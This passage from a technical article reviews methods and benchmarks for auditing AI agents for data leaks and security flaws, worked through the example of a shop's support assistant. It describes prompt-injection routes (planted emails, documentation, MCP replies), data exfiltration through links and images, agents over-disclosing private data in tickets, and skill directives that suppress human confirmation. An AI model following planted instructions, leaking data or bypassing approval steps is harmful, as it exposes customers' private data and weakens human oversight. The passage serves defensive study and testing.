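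The support assistant has all three, and researchers have demonstrated attacks on similar systems. Willison describes one by Zenity Labs in which a support email automatically became a ticket in another system, where a coding agent read it. The agent's users never saw the email inbox, so a diagram of the agent alone would have left out the attacker's entry point.

The test is quick and needs no list of possible attacks. It also explains why Willison distrusts filters said to stop 95% of attacks, since someone who can email the shop for free can keep trying. He notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the routes by which data can leave, but it can be difficult to block them all. In 2026, he reported that a researcher had found a hole in the Claude chatbot's web-fetching tool, which Anthropic had designed to prevent this kind of theft.

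However, the trifecta concerns only stolen data. If a planted instruction makes the assistant refund £5,000, the shop loses money, but no private data leaves. An email that plants a false note in memory or fills the ticket system with invented complaints can also do harm without exposing private data. Nor does the trifecta cover the contractor who reads Ms Khan's address in a log, because no attacker is involved.

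### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the related rule that counts changes as well as communication. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

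An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta illustrates the options with an imaginary email assistant, and they apply to the shop as follows.

| Properties kept | Meta's email assistant | The shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads only mail from trusted senders | Could not serve new customers |
| A and C | Has no sensitive data or systems | Could answer only general questions |
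| A and B | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Could write only to the verified sender, with staff approving refunds |

The last design fits the shop best, but opening a ticket and saving a memory also change something, so the rule, read literally, would require a check on those too. Meta allows an agent to switch between combinations if the switch breaks the attack path. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then gain access to internal systems once its external communication has been turned off.

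Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) welcomes the rule's attention to changes, which means the rule covers the £5,000 refund, but objects that Meta's diagram marks A and C together as safe. If the shop removed every tool except `read_email` and `open_ticket`, a stranger's email could still produce a ticket with a false refund approval. Meta might reply that the ticket system is sensitive, which would add property B, but by that standard nearly all useful systems would count as sensitive.

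The exception for agents with all three properties is only as reliable as the check it depends on. Meta's Instagram support assistant took requests from strangers, had access to accounts and could send login codes, but the code that should have checked the address failed. Meta acknowledges that people may approve warnings blindly and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. Over-sharing is often such a mistake, so a shop that followed the rule could still put too much private data in its tickets.

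### Counting the shop's source-sink pairs

Both rules help a reviewer decide whether an agent needs closer examination, but they don't show which data can leak where. To work that out, the reviewer can list every pair of source and sink.

Suppose Ms Khan writes from her verified address about a late parcel. The assistant looks up the order, issues a refund, opens a ticket so that staff can chase the courier, and replies. With six sources and six sinks, there are 36 pairs. The reviewer separates Ms Khan's record from other customers' data because a reply may need her record but never theirs.

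| Source | Reply | Link or image | Ticket | Payment service | Model provider | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's own record | Needed | Finding | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Other customers' records and emails | Finding | Finding | Finding | No route | Finding | Finding |
| Sender's current email | Needed | Finding | Needed | No route | Needed | Needed |
| Memory of the sender's past conversations | Minor | Finding | Finding | No route | Needed | Finding |
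| Internal staff notes | Finding | Finding | Minor | No route | Minor | Minor |
| Credentials | No route | No route | No route | Needed | Needed | Finding |

The task needs 12 pairs, which leaves 24. For example, the payment service and the model provider each need their own credential, and the logs need enough detail to explain the refund later.

Another seven pairs have no route. `issue_refund` sends only an order number and an amount, so it can't pass on an email or a staff note. The shop's software keeps credentials out of the prompt, so the model can't put them in a reply, link or ticket. The reviewer should confirm both points in the code before crossing these pairs out.

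Of the remaining 17 pairs, four are minor. Memory can reach the reply, but this only tells Ms Khan about her own past conversations if replies go to the verified sender. Staff notes can reach the tickets, logs and provider, but they contain no customer data. The other 13 pairs can be grouped into six findings, because several share a cause.

| Finding | Pairs | Attacker needed? | Severity | Fix |
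|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply can contain another customer's data | 1 | Yes | High | Open only the verified sender's record and messages |
| A link or image can carry data to an outside server | 5 | Yes | High | Remove links and images, except those to the shop's own fixed pages |
| A search by name can return other customers, whose details reach tickets, logs and the provider | 3 | No | Medium | Search by order number or verified address |
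| Old complaints can end up in new tickets and logs | 2 | No | Medium | Keep memory out of both |
| Logs may contain credentials | 1 | No | Medium | Remove credentials before writing logs |
| A reply can quote internal staff notes | 1 | No | Low | Exclude the notes from the search |

The severity ratings use the scale in the shop's review prompt. A live test would be needed to show whether the model follows a planted instruction and whether the ticket system loads images automatically.

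The next step is to check the individual pieces of data in the 12 needed pairs. A ticket needs the order number from Ms Khan's record, but probably not her home address or everything she bought last year. A reviewer who only crossed out whole pairs would miss this.

### Excess data in AgentRaft's tests

AgentRaft automates that check by running an agent and comparing what it sends with what the task requires. Lin and colleagues define over-exposed data as anything from the source that reaches a third party, minus what the user asked to share and what the task cannot do without:

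over-exposed = sent − (requested ∪ necessary)

In the auditor example, the agent sent the date, amount, card number and security code. The user requested the date and amount, and the task needed nothing else, so the card number and security code were over-exposed.

The test has three stages:

1. AgentRaft builds a graph of the tools. It first checks whether one tool's output has a suitable format to be another's input, then has a language model judge whether the connection makes sense.
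2. It finds paths through the graph from a source to a sink, and writes realistic requests that should lead the agent along each path. Each request specifies which fields the user wants to share.
3. It runs the agent, records the data at each tool and looks for the other fields, even if the agent has reworded them. Three language models then vote on whether the task would fail without each extra field.

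Lin and colleagues first tried this on four agents they had built from common types of tools. The agents had 73 sources and 29 sinks in total. Matching each agent's sources with its own sinks gives 530 pairs, which would be slow to check by hand. AgentRaft tested 474 paths and reported over-exposure in 319. People confirmed 295 of these, a precision of 92.48%.

The share of real problems that AgentRaft finds is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of them. The 98.68% coverage that Lin and colleagues report for 150 requests in an office setting means 75 of the 76 affected paths that AgentRaft itself had found earlier. The figure is better evidence that the graph saves effort, since the same voting system found only nine of the 76 when the requests were written randomly.

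They then tested the software behind five existing agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. The agents over-exposed data in 759 of the 2,337 paths they completed (32.48%). In the runs with a leak, 79.57% of the fields sent were excess.

All five agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and simulated tools, so the rates don't describe the products as people normally use them. But the software around the model clearly mattered, since over-exposure occurred in 11.67% of completed requests with Claude Code and 33.60% with Codex. Developers can therefore reduce leaks by changing how much retrieved data the software passes along, without waiting for a better model.

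The shop needs to adjust the definition in two ways. Customers rarely specify which fields the assistant may share, so the shop has to decide this in advance. AgentRaft also excludes data that moves between components working solely for the user, but the shop should count its logs and tickets as sinks because contractors and support staff read them.

### Why tickets scored worst in ToolPrivacyBench

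*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined such internal sinks in 2,150 test cases. Nine models carried out business tasks with several steps, such as registering a patient, taking payment and handing the case to another team. No attacker was involved, and simulated business systems recorded everything the models sent them.

Each case has a table showing which private facts each tool needs. If Ms Khan's email mentions that the parcel contains supplies for a health condition, a similar table for her request might look like this.

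| Private fact | `issue_refund` | `open_ticket` | `send_reply` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Name | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Home address | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Past orders | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Health condition | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The main score, the Field Opportunity-Normalized Over-Disclosure Rate (FOR), is the share of opportunities for unnecessary disclosure that the agent took. If the assistant calls each tool once, the table contains 11 such opportunities. Suppose it puts Ms Khan's name, address and health condition in the ticket and makes no other mistakes. Its overall FOR is then 3/11, or 27%, and its FOR for the ticket alone is 3/4, or 75%.

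Tickets had the highest FOR of any sink in the benchmark, at 51.43%. When a ticket did not need a private fact that the agent had, the agent included it about half the time. Among the sinks for which Hu and colleagues give figures, messages handing work to another team came next, at 34.79%. One ticket can offer many opportunities to leak a fact, so the share of tickets that leaked something may not be half.

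This probably happens because tickets and handoffs prompt agents to summarize everything so far. In one case, GPT-5.5 handled a patient's data appropriately in the early steps, then put the symptoms, insurance type and card digits into an administrative handoff. In another, an agent helped replace a leaked software key and then repeated the key in its report. Restricting the structured fields would not have prevented this, since a model can write the same facts into a free-text description. More than 80% of the descriptions, messages and work notes that agents filled in contained at least one unnecessary private fact.

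On the cases that Hu and colleagues wrote from scratch, the models did the tasks well, scoring from 92.23 to 97.70 out of 100, but their overall FOR ranged from 16.50% to 28.58%. The category closest to the shop, e-commerce after-sales service, had a FOR of 27.83%. A shop that tested only whether customers got their refunds could miss the problem.

The scores depend on what the annotators counted as necessary. In doubtful cases, they allowed tickets to contain only information such as status, priority and next steps. A real support team might reasonably want the customer's name too. The agents also didn't receive the full table of permitted facts, so the benchmark measures how they behave without detailed rules. Hu and colleagues caution that the benchmark doesn't estimate how often such incidents happen at real companies.

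The shop could give `open_ticket` fixed fields for the order number, type of problem and next step, with a link to the customer's record for staff who have permission to open it. If staff need a free-text note, the shop should run a second check on it for addresses, health details and other facts the ticket doesn't need.

### Combining code analysis with a model's judgement

AgentRaft and ToolPrivacyBench observe agents as they run. A reviewer can also look for leak paths in the code before launch. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that finds possible leaks, changes the code and then attacks the result.

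In the first part, ordinary program analysis reads the Python code without running it and extracts the agents, their tools, their prompts and the places where they read or write memory. It also marks every tool that sends data out of the application. For the shop, the resulting map would show that customer records can enter the prompt and that `send_reply` can send text to an outside address.

The code alone doesn't show how sensitive the text is. A variable called `notes` might contain opening hours or a customer's medical history. A language model reads the code, prompts and tool descriptions, and labels each point in the flow with categories such as personal data, credentials or internal instructions. Each point also inherits the labels of the data that feeds it. If `look_up_customer` returns personal data, the prompt gets that label, and so does the ticket written from the prompt.

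Inheriting labels is cautious but can flag a harmless ticket containing only an order number. The pipeline therefore ranks the paths by the danger of the final operation, the attacker's ability to influence it and the sensitivity of the data. It then changes the riskiest paths, for example by removing unnecessary fields or restricting where a tool can send data. After that, it runs normal tasks and simulated attacks, and uses any failures to guide another round of changes.

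Shukla and colleagues tested the pipeline on five applications. Before the changes, the most effective attacks used urgency or pressure and succeeded between 26.7% and 58.4% of the time. Afterwards, they failed in four applications and succeeded 7.4% of the time in the fifth. When the researchers skipped the analysis and applied every type of change everywhere, more attacks succeeded in all five applications and fewer normal tasks worked than when they used it. The final tests used the same four types of attack that had guided the repairs, so a new type might succeed more often.

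The repairs also had drawbacks. A human-resources assistant completed all its normal tasks before them but only 76.9% afterwards. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, agents completed 72.2% of tasks during attacks with the pipeline, compared with 37.0% with the benchmark's default defence. Overall resistance to attack was also higher with the pipeline, at 74.1% compared with 66.7%, but in the tests based on the messaging service Slack it was 80%, compared with 100% for the default defence. The default defence had blocked those attacks by refusing to act on anything suspicious.

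Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that applications with many users need stronger access checks and better separation of users' data than the pipeline provides. The support assistant is such an application. The pipeline might remove unnecessary fields from the assistant's replies, but the shop would still need its own code to check that the record belongs to the person who wrote the email.

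## How many real flaws the reviews find

Nobody has tested the shop's review prompt, but several research teams tested other reviews in 2026. They usually ran the reviews on software with known flaws and counted how many appeared in the report. The share found ranged from almost none to nearly all, partly because the teams counted in different ways.

### Recall, precision and unmatched findings

Suppose an engineer plants ten flaws in a copy of the assistant. The review produces twelve findings, and six of them match planted flaws.

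- Recall = known flaws found ÷ all known flaws = 6/10 = 60%
- Precision = real findings ÷ all findings = 6/12 = 50%

The precision figure is correct only if all six unmatched findings are false. If the engineer confirms that three of them are real flaws that nobody planted, precision rises to 9/12, or 75%. Recall becomes 9/13, or 69%, and even that may be too high, because the copy could contain flaws that nobody has noticed.

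Such corrections can be large. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) checked the first finding their method produced for each of 50 functions. Of these findings, 23 matched the flaw they were looking for and 14 described other real flaws. Counting those 14 raised precision from 46% to 74%.

Unmatched findings can also be wrong, even when every run reports them. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) compared Claude models with their own company's rule-based scanner. In one small application, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection that the scanner had missed and that was probably real. In another, all 25 runs reported one in a function that printed the query but never sent it to a database. Somebody had to read the code to tell the two cases apart.

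Researchers also need a rule for what counts as a match. *Agent Audit* requires the right file and line. Tal and colleagues accepted any finding of the right type, anywhere in the project. Liu and Böhme required the right cause and the conditions under which it does harm. Suppose the planted flaw is that `send_reply` accepts any address. A finding that explains the leak correctly but cites the line where emails enter the prompt would fail the first rule, while a vague warning about leaks might pass the second. The third rule is the most useful to an engineer fixing the flaw, but it requires someone to judge every explanation.

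Two further checks make a score more trustworthy. The first is to make sure the model hasn't looked up the answer. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) had to forbid web browsing after some agents found published reports of the flaws they were supposed to discover. The second is to repeat the review on the repaired code. Liu and Böhme's method explained 39 of 50 known flaws, but in six cases it reported the same flaw after the repair, so it may have been reacting to something else in the code.

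### From 535 flagged components to 44 vulnerabilities

Most of these tests concern ordinary code, but *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that reviews agents by combining review skills with runtime tests.

They wrote ten skills based on the OWASP Agentic Top 10. Each has four parts: a scope naming the functions or modules to examine, detection rules describing suspicious code, conditions that must hold before the code counts as a weakness, and an output format. For the shop, the scope of one skill could be every function that sends email. Its detection rule would match an address supplied by the model, and its condition would be that no code compares that address with the verified sender's.

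The full process has five steps:

1. Program analysis maps the agent's components and how they call each other and pass data.
2. Claude Code applies the ten skills to the agent's code. AgentLens also searches public vulnerability databases for flaws in similar components. It attaches the weaknesses from both sources to the map.
3. It adds the agent's guardrails, such as input checks and approval steps.
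4. It traces paths from places where outside text can enter to sensitive operations, such as running a command or changing a file, and removes duplicates.
5. A language model writes a test for each path and places it in a realistic task of up to five turns. The agent then runs the task with its normal defences, and AgentLens checks whether anything forbidden happened. Security experts review the results.

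Lv and colleagues applied this to five popular coding agents.

| Agent | Flagged components | Paths | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

The largest reduction came before any test ran, when AgentLens narrowed Goose's 303 flagged components to 12 distinct paths through them. Goose had so many flagged components because its tools accept outside values with little checking. A developer given only the list of components would have had far more to read and no indication of which ones an outsider could reach.

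About 63% of the paths led to a confirmed vulnerability. The ten skills flagged components, while the tests examined paths, so this figure isn't the skills' precision. A failed test doesn't prove that a path is safe, since a different test might succeed. The whole process took about 40 minutes per agent.

Twelve of the flaws have CVE identifiers, the standard public labels for known vulnerabilities. Several involve indirect prompt injection, in which hostile text arrives in a project's documentation, a code comment or a reply from an MCP server.

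A flaw in Aider shows why it helps to follow a path through the code. When a user's request contains a web address, one function asks the user to confirm and passes the address to a second function, which fetches it. Neither function checks whether the address belongs to an internal system that outsiders shouldn't reach, although the confirmation looks like a safeguard.

However, the test for this flaw included both a direct instruction from the tester to fetch the address and text in the project's documentation. The test proves that Aider lacks the check, but not that a stranger's document could trigger the request by itself. The shop would have to test these cases separately, because a stranger controls the email but not the system prompt.

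### Fifteen of 20 known OpenClaw flaws

Nobody has a complete list of flaws in those five agents, so recall can't be calculated from the 44 vulnerabilities. To measure recall, Lv and colleagues collected 20 publicly known flaws in one version of OpenClaw, the personal-agent software. AgentLens found 15 of them, a recall of 75%, with no false positives. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens used, found 0, 2 and 2 of the 20 flaws in three runs without AgentLens.

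The model's training data may have included descriptions of some of these flaws, but the model did poorly without AgentLens, which suggests that memorization doesn't explain AgentLens's success. The comparison is good evidence that the whole process finds more flaws than the model alone. It doesn't show how much the written skills contributed, because AgentLens also had a map of the agent and information about flaws in other software, and could test suspected flaws at runtime.

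Lv and colleagues tried to separate some of these contributions by removing one part at a time in tests on Aider. AgentLens found fewer vulnerabilities when they removed any one of the weakness labels, the guardrail information, the paths or the multi-turn tasks. Without the guardrail information, some tests failed because Aider's filters blocked them. But removing the weakness labels took out both the skills' findings and the public vulnerability reports, so the effect of the skills alone remains unknown. Every version also kept some form of runtime testing.

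The shop therefore can't expect 75% recall from pasting ten similar skills into a chat. Its agent also differs from the coding agents that Lv and colleagues mainly tested, and they warn that other kinds of agent may have different tools and risks.

Newer models might also narrow the gap. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 5 in the same scanner. Opus 4.6 found an average of 65 confirmed security flaws per run, and Opus 5 found 76.5. AgentLens doesn't seem to depend on one model, though, since it found seven vulnerabilities in Aider with GLM-5.2, about as many as with Claude.

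### Why Agent Audit did worse outside its own benchmark

Agent Audit, the rule-based scanner for agent code, found 40 of the 42 known flaws in its developers' benchmark of 22 samples. It also reported six false positives, giving it a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 of the flaws. Lv and colleagues then compared Agent Audit with AgentLens and AgentFuzz, a tool that tests running agents with single prompts. They ran the tools on Aider and Langflow, a program for building AI applications.

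| Software | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Part of the difference comes from what each test counted. Agent Audit's benchmark counts a finding as correct if it points to the right line, whereas Lv and colleagues required a flaw that mattered when the agent ran. In Langflow, the scanner reported harmless dummy passwords in test files. More than half of the flaws in its own benchmark involved credentials or MCP settings, which a scanner can often recognise from a single file.

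The scanner doesn't follow data from one function to another, so it has trouble finding flaws that span several components, like the one in Aider's web fetching. It also analyses Python much more thoroughly than other languages. Its developers chose the benchmark samples, so the samples may suit its rules unusually well. The second comparison may be biased against the scanner, since it comes from the developers of a competing tool.

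The results are compatible if Agent Audit is good at detecting the patterns in its rules but poor at determining whether an attacker can exploit them. It scanned 22,009 lines of code in under a second, so the shop could run it after every change to the assistant's Python code, alongside a fuller review.

### How much a better prompt helps

Galea Curmi and Wilde came closer to testing the prompt itself. They reviewed a gateway (software that passes requests to language models) whose flaws were not public at the time. A scanner chose files that looked risky, and a model examined them and then rechecked its own findings. A separate review confirmed which findings were real.

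The minimal prompt asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in a file. The detailed prompt added a role, a table of vulnerability types, a severity scale and guidance on false positives and existing defences. A third version also included a map of how the program's functions connect and where data flows. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and code map |
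|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The detailed prompt helped every model. GPT-5.5 found only 8% more flaws, which could be chance with two runs. GLM-5.1 found more than twice as many, but the share of its reports that were false or unconfirmed also rose, from 13.3% to 28.4%. Once the detailed prompt was in place, adding the code map helped only the smallest model. Because these effects differ between models, a team that changes models should test its prompt again.

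These gains are much smaller than AgentLens's advantage over the bare model. This suggests better wording explains only part of AgentLens's success, although the two studies used different software and counted results differently. Even the minimal prompt in this study was used with a scanner that chose the files.

Neef and colleagues found that a longer prompt made little difference. They tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw, using five prompts, from "Find vuln." to a detailed role with a four-step procedure. Detection rates ranged from 35% for Qwen 3.5 to 63% for Claude Opus 4.6. Prompts that named one type of flaw generally worked better than open-ended ones.

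The researchers always named the correct type of flaw, which a real reviewer wouldn't know in advance. A reviewer could instead run a separate review for each likely type. The shop could split its prompt this way, with one run for tool permissions and another for leaks into logs, but nobody has tested whether this works as well for agents.

Rechecking findings can also discard real problems. Across the 24 configurations that Galea Curmi and Wilde compared, the models kept 3,979 confirmed problems and wrongly rejected 455 others, about a tenth of the total. These figures include ordinary bugs and count a problem once for each configuration that found it. Liu and Böhme saw a larger loss when they added three agents to debate and filter their method's findings. The number of findings to read for each known flaw fell from 7.9 to 2.8, but the method found only 18 of the 50 flaws instead of 39.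 Anthropic's review command doesn't list the findings it rejects, so a developer couldn't see such a loss.

### Asking what the developer assumed

Liu and Böhme's method, Creed, gets its results from a single prompt. Instead of listing types of flaw, the prompt has the model work through the developer's assumptions:

1. Identify what the code does, both in detail and as a whole.
2. Infer what the developer must have believed for this to be safe.
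3. Judge whether each belief is reasonable.
4. Work out when it would be false.
5. Report the vulnerabilities that follow.

In one example, a function cancels a payment after checking that the payment belongs to the right website. This check doesn't stop another user of the same site from cancelling the payment, though the developer seems to have believed it was enough authorisation.

In another case, a login function gives the same error message whether the username or the password is wrong, so that strangers can't find out who has an account. But the function does extra work when the username exists, and the delay can still reveal that the account exists. Creed was the only method in the comparison to find this flaw.

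Liu and Böhme tested it on 50 functions with recently published flaws, written in ten programming languages. All the methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Method | Flaws explained, out of 50 | Total findings | Findings per explained flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creed | 39 | 310 | 7.9 |
| Expert prompt with extended thinking | 34 | 384 | 11.3 |
| Expert prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 27 | 141 | 5.2 |
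| VulTrial, several agents that debate | 21 | 69 | 3.3 |
| RepoAudit, code analysis with a model | 1 | 8 | 8.0 |

RepoAudit's result is low mainly because only two of the flaws were of a kind it can detect, so the comparison with the two expert prompts is more informative. Creed did worse when Liu and Böhme removed any one of the three steps they tested. It explained 30 flaws without the first step, 33 without the third and 33 without the fourth. The questions themselves therefore seem to help, in addition to making the model write more.

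The test is easier than a real review in one way, because each model received a function known to contain a flaw instead of having to find it among thousands. Seeing only one function also caused false alarms. Ten of the 13 wrong first findings described dangers that code elsewhere already prevented.

Creed also missed flaws that depended on an application's own rules. Finding one of them required knowing that a user who can't download a file shouldn't be able to share it. This is a good reason to put the shop's business rules in the review prompt. A model can guess that `issue_refund` assumes the order belongs to the sender, but it has to be told that only managers may refund orders older than 90 days.

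Creed's questions could be useful for reviewing agents because many agent flaws begin with a mistaken assumption, such as that text in memory comes from the shop. But Liu and Böhme tested ordinary functions, not agents, so this benefit is likely but unproven.

### Scores for generated threat models

A threat model is harder to score than a list of code flaws because many of its entries describe things that could happen. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do the scoring. Its system reads a code repository, writes threats, expands them into attack trees, matches each step to a public catalogue of attack techniques and proposes fixes.

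Three model raters scored each item from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. A fourth could confirm or lower their scores. Leo and colleagues compared the system with a single agent that used the same model to write everything in one output.

| Part of the threat model | ThreatForest | Single output |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matches to known techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
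| Fixes | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The low score for technique matching came from the small text-similarity model ThreatForest uses for that step. For example, it matched "an insider already has database permissions" to a technique for running code on a cloud service. The simpler approach did better on everything except attack trees, and cost $1.33 per application instead of $7.78. ThreatForest was broader, listing an average of 240 attack steps compared with 87. A team may prefer the simpler approach for a few good threats to discuss, or ThreatForest for a long list to check.

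None of these scores measures recall, because the raters judged completeness without an independent list of the threats each application faced. ThreatForest listed 12 threats for each of the seven applications, which ranged from a travel service to a factory system, so its count doesn't indicate how many threats an application actually faced.

Using models as judges adds another uncertainty, because the raters belonged to the same model family as the writer and could share its blind spots. A judge from a different family gave scores within one level of theirs 97.6% of the time, but that is easy to achieve on a five-level scale. Their scores matched exactly only about half the time, and the outside judge was more generous. Human experts can correct the scores, but this wasn't required for the published figures.

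*Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling* (Batista, 2025) compared generated threats with a threat model written by hand for one internal web application. Batista ran STRIDE GPT with three models that are now old and four prompts: the standard one, one with extra reasoning steps, one with examples of vague threats to avoid, and one with both additions. A model judge scored the results from 1 to 5. Agreement with the reference threats made up 30% of the score, technical plausibility 10%, and coverage of the same targets, weaknesses and attacks 20% each.

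No model or prompt was best in every STRIDE category. The combined prompt produced the highest score in three of the six: tampering, repudiation and elevation of privilege. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the highest score overall, 4.37 for spoofing, when given the examples of vague threats. With the combined prompt, it scored 3.12 for spoofing. Each score is an average of three runs on one application, so small differences are weak evidence that one prompt is better than another.

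Plausibility was high for every combination of model, prompt and category, even when the threats had little in common with the reference. This fits Adam Shostack's complaint that a poor threat model can convince a non-expert. A reader who asks only whether each threat sounds technically correct will probably approve nearly all of them.

The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also one of the models tested. It usually gave the lowest scores to the threats it had written itself, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. A more serious problem is that a valid threat could lower the score if it was missing from the handwritten list, just as an unmatched code finding can lower precision.

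A model judge is more reliable when it answers a narrow question and people check its answers. Liu and Böhme used a judge from a different model family to decide whether a finding explained a known flaw. It agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 samples. The researchers also checked every match it accepted and found one mistake.

### Running the same review twice

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings. All ten started with the same list of suspicious matches, so nearly all the variation came from the model changing its verdicts. On average, three scans recovered 75.8% of the findings from all ten, and five recovered 85.7%. These percentages count findings rather than confirmed flaws, so the share of real flaws recovered may differ.

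Galea Curmi and Wilde measured how consistently each model found the same confirmed flaws by dividing the number found in both of two runs by the number found in either. This overlap ranged from 35% to 83%, depending on the model. Together, the 24 configurations found 265 security flaws, but the best one found only 160 in its two runs. Thirty-eight flaws were each found by only one model, so using a second model can find flaws that repeating the first would miss. The code probably contains more than 265 security flaws, since other experiments on it revealed 65 more problems, including ordinary bugs.

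AgentLens looks steadier, with seven or eight confirmed vulnerabilities in each of five runs on Aider. But Lv and colleagues repeated only the steps that write and run the tests, reusing the same map and weakness labels. The results might have varied more if they had also repeated the ten skills.

Repetition across runs is a useful guide to which findings to check first. In Tal and colleagues' tests, 134 of 158 findings that matched the reference scanner appeared in all five runs, whereas 80 of 161 unmatched ones appeared only once. Deleting the findings that don't appear in every run is still unwise, because a finding that appears once can be real, and the false SQL injection appeared every time.

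A model can also give consistent results and still miss flaws. In Neef and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result in all three runs 95% of the time, partly because it kept missing the same flaws. None of their six models found the known flaw in one plugin. In Tal and colleagues' largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort gave nearly identical results each time, yet missed every case in which a user could reach files outside the intended folder. The rule-based scanner found them all, but its findings were also used to define the correct answers.

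The shop could run its review three times with one model and once with another, combine the findings, and have an engineer check those that appeared only once. It should also repeat the review before changing the prompt. If a new version finds seven of the ten planted flaws and the old one found six, one run of each isn't enough to tell which is better.

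## Question wording, false alarms and disagreement in screening agent skills

The studies of prompt wording so far used a few dozen functions or a handful of applications. Skills allow a much larger comparison, because public registries and code repositories hold hundreds of thousands of them and several companies have built scanners to check them before installation. A skill is also mostly prose, so the reviewer has to work out what the text would make an agent do. Many scanners ask a language model to do this and give it a fixed list of threats, much like the review prompts above.

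NVIDIA presents *SkillSpector*, a typical scanner, as a way to answer the question "Is this skill safe to install?" Its documentation lists 64 patterns in 16 categories, and each match adds between 5 and 50 points to a risk score. In an optional second stage, a model uses the context to remove false positives. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* also combines pattern rules with a model used as a judge. Sentry's *skill-scanner* (2026) is itself a skill, in which a script finds suspicious patterns and the agent must then "evaluate intent and filter false positives".

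Suppose the shop finds a public skill for tracking parcels. The skill's script reads the courier's API key (25 points), starts another program (25) and sends a tracking number to the courier (10). SkillSpector multiplies the total of 60 by 1.3 because the skill includes a script, giving 78, which means "do not install". But a parcel tracker can hardly work without a key and a request to the courier. The model stage might remove these findings if it correctly identifies the skill's purpose.

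### Instructions not to ask

A search for malicious skills can miss other risks. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied oversight directives, instructions that change how much control people have over an agent. Loosening directives let the agent act with less human involvement, for example by publishing a release without confirmation, while tightening directives require more, for example by making the agent wait for approval.

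Most loosening directives exist for convenience, and Sanko and Tian saw no sign of malicious intent. However, these directives remove a checkpoint that could catch a misunderstood task or a planted instruction. Approval screens offer less protection if a skill instructs the agent to use a setting that suppresses them.

Sanko and Tian collected 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public GitHub repositories and split them into sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code. They used 36 search patterns, such as "without asking", to pick out 1.37 million candidates. The patterns couldn't settle the meaning, because "push without confirmation" loosens oversight in a list of steps but tightens it under the heading "Never". The researchers therefore wrote a codebook with three main questions:

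1. Does the text concern human control over the agent?
2. Does it instruct the agent, or only describe something?
3. Does it leave people with more control or less?

Sanko labelled or reviewed 2,097 candidates, and a model independently labelled 1,000 of them. On the final test set, their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained a detector to label the rest.

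An estimated 36.4% of distinct candidates tightened oversight and 13.3% loosened it. About one skill in 17, or roughly 88,000 skills, contained a loosening directive. The most common kind was a permission flag, such as a `--yes` setting that turns off a program's confirmation prompts. About 70% of loosening directives applied in all circumstances, rather than only in specific ones such as automated tests.

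Loosening directives were more common in skills where mistakes could do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of oversight language, those that ran shell commands, installed packages or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening directive. They did not contain more tightening directives to offset this. The search patterns caught only an estimated 32% of loosening directives, so the true number is probably higher. The study measured the content of skills and did not test whether agents obey the directives.

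### The same model with a different question

Sanko and Tian then tested whether SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner could find these directives. They used 400 labelled candidates, 61 of which loosened oversight. A candidate counted as flagged if the scanner quoted it or reported a problem of at least medium severity on its line.

They compared the results using F1, which combines precision and recall:

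F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Flagging all 400 candidates would give 100% recall but only 15% precision, for an F1 of 0.26.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flags that fell on tightening directives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns alone | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 24% |
| Cisco, rules only | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 29% |
| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 13% |
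| SkillSpector, rules only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 29% |
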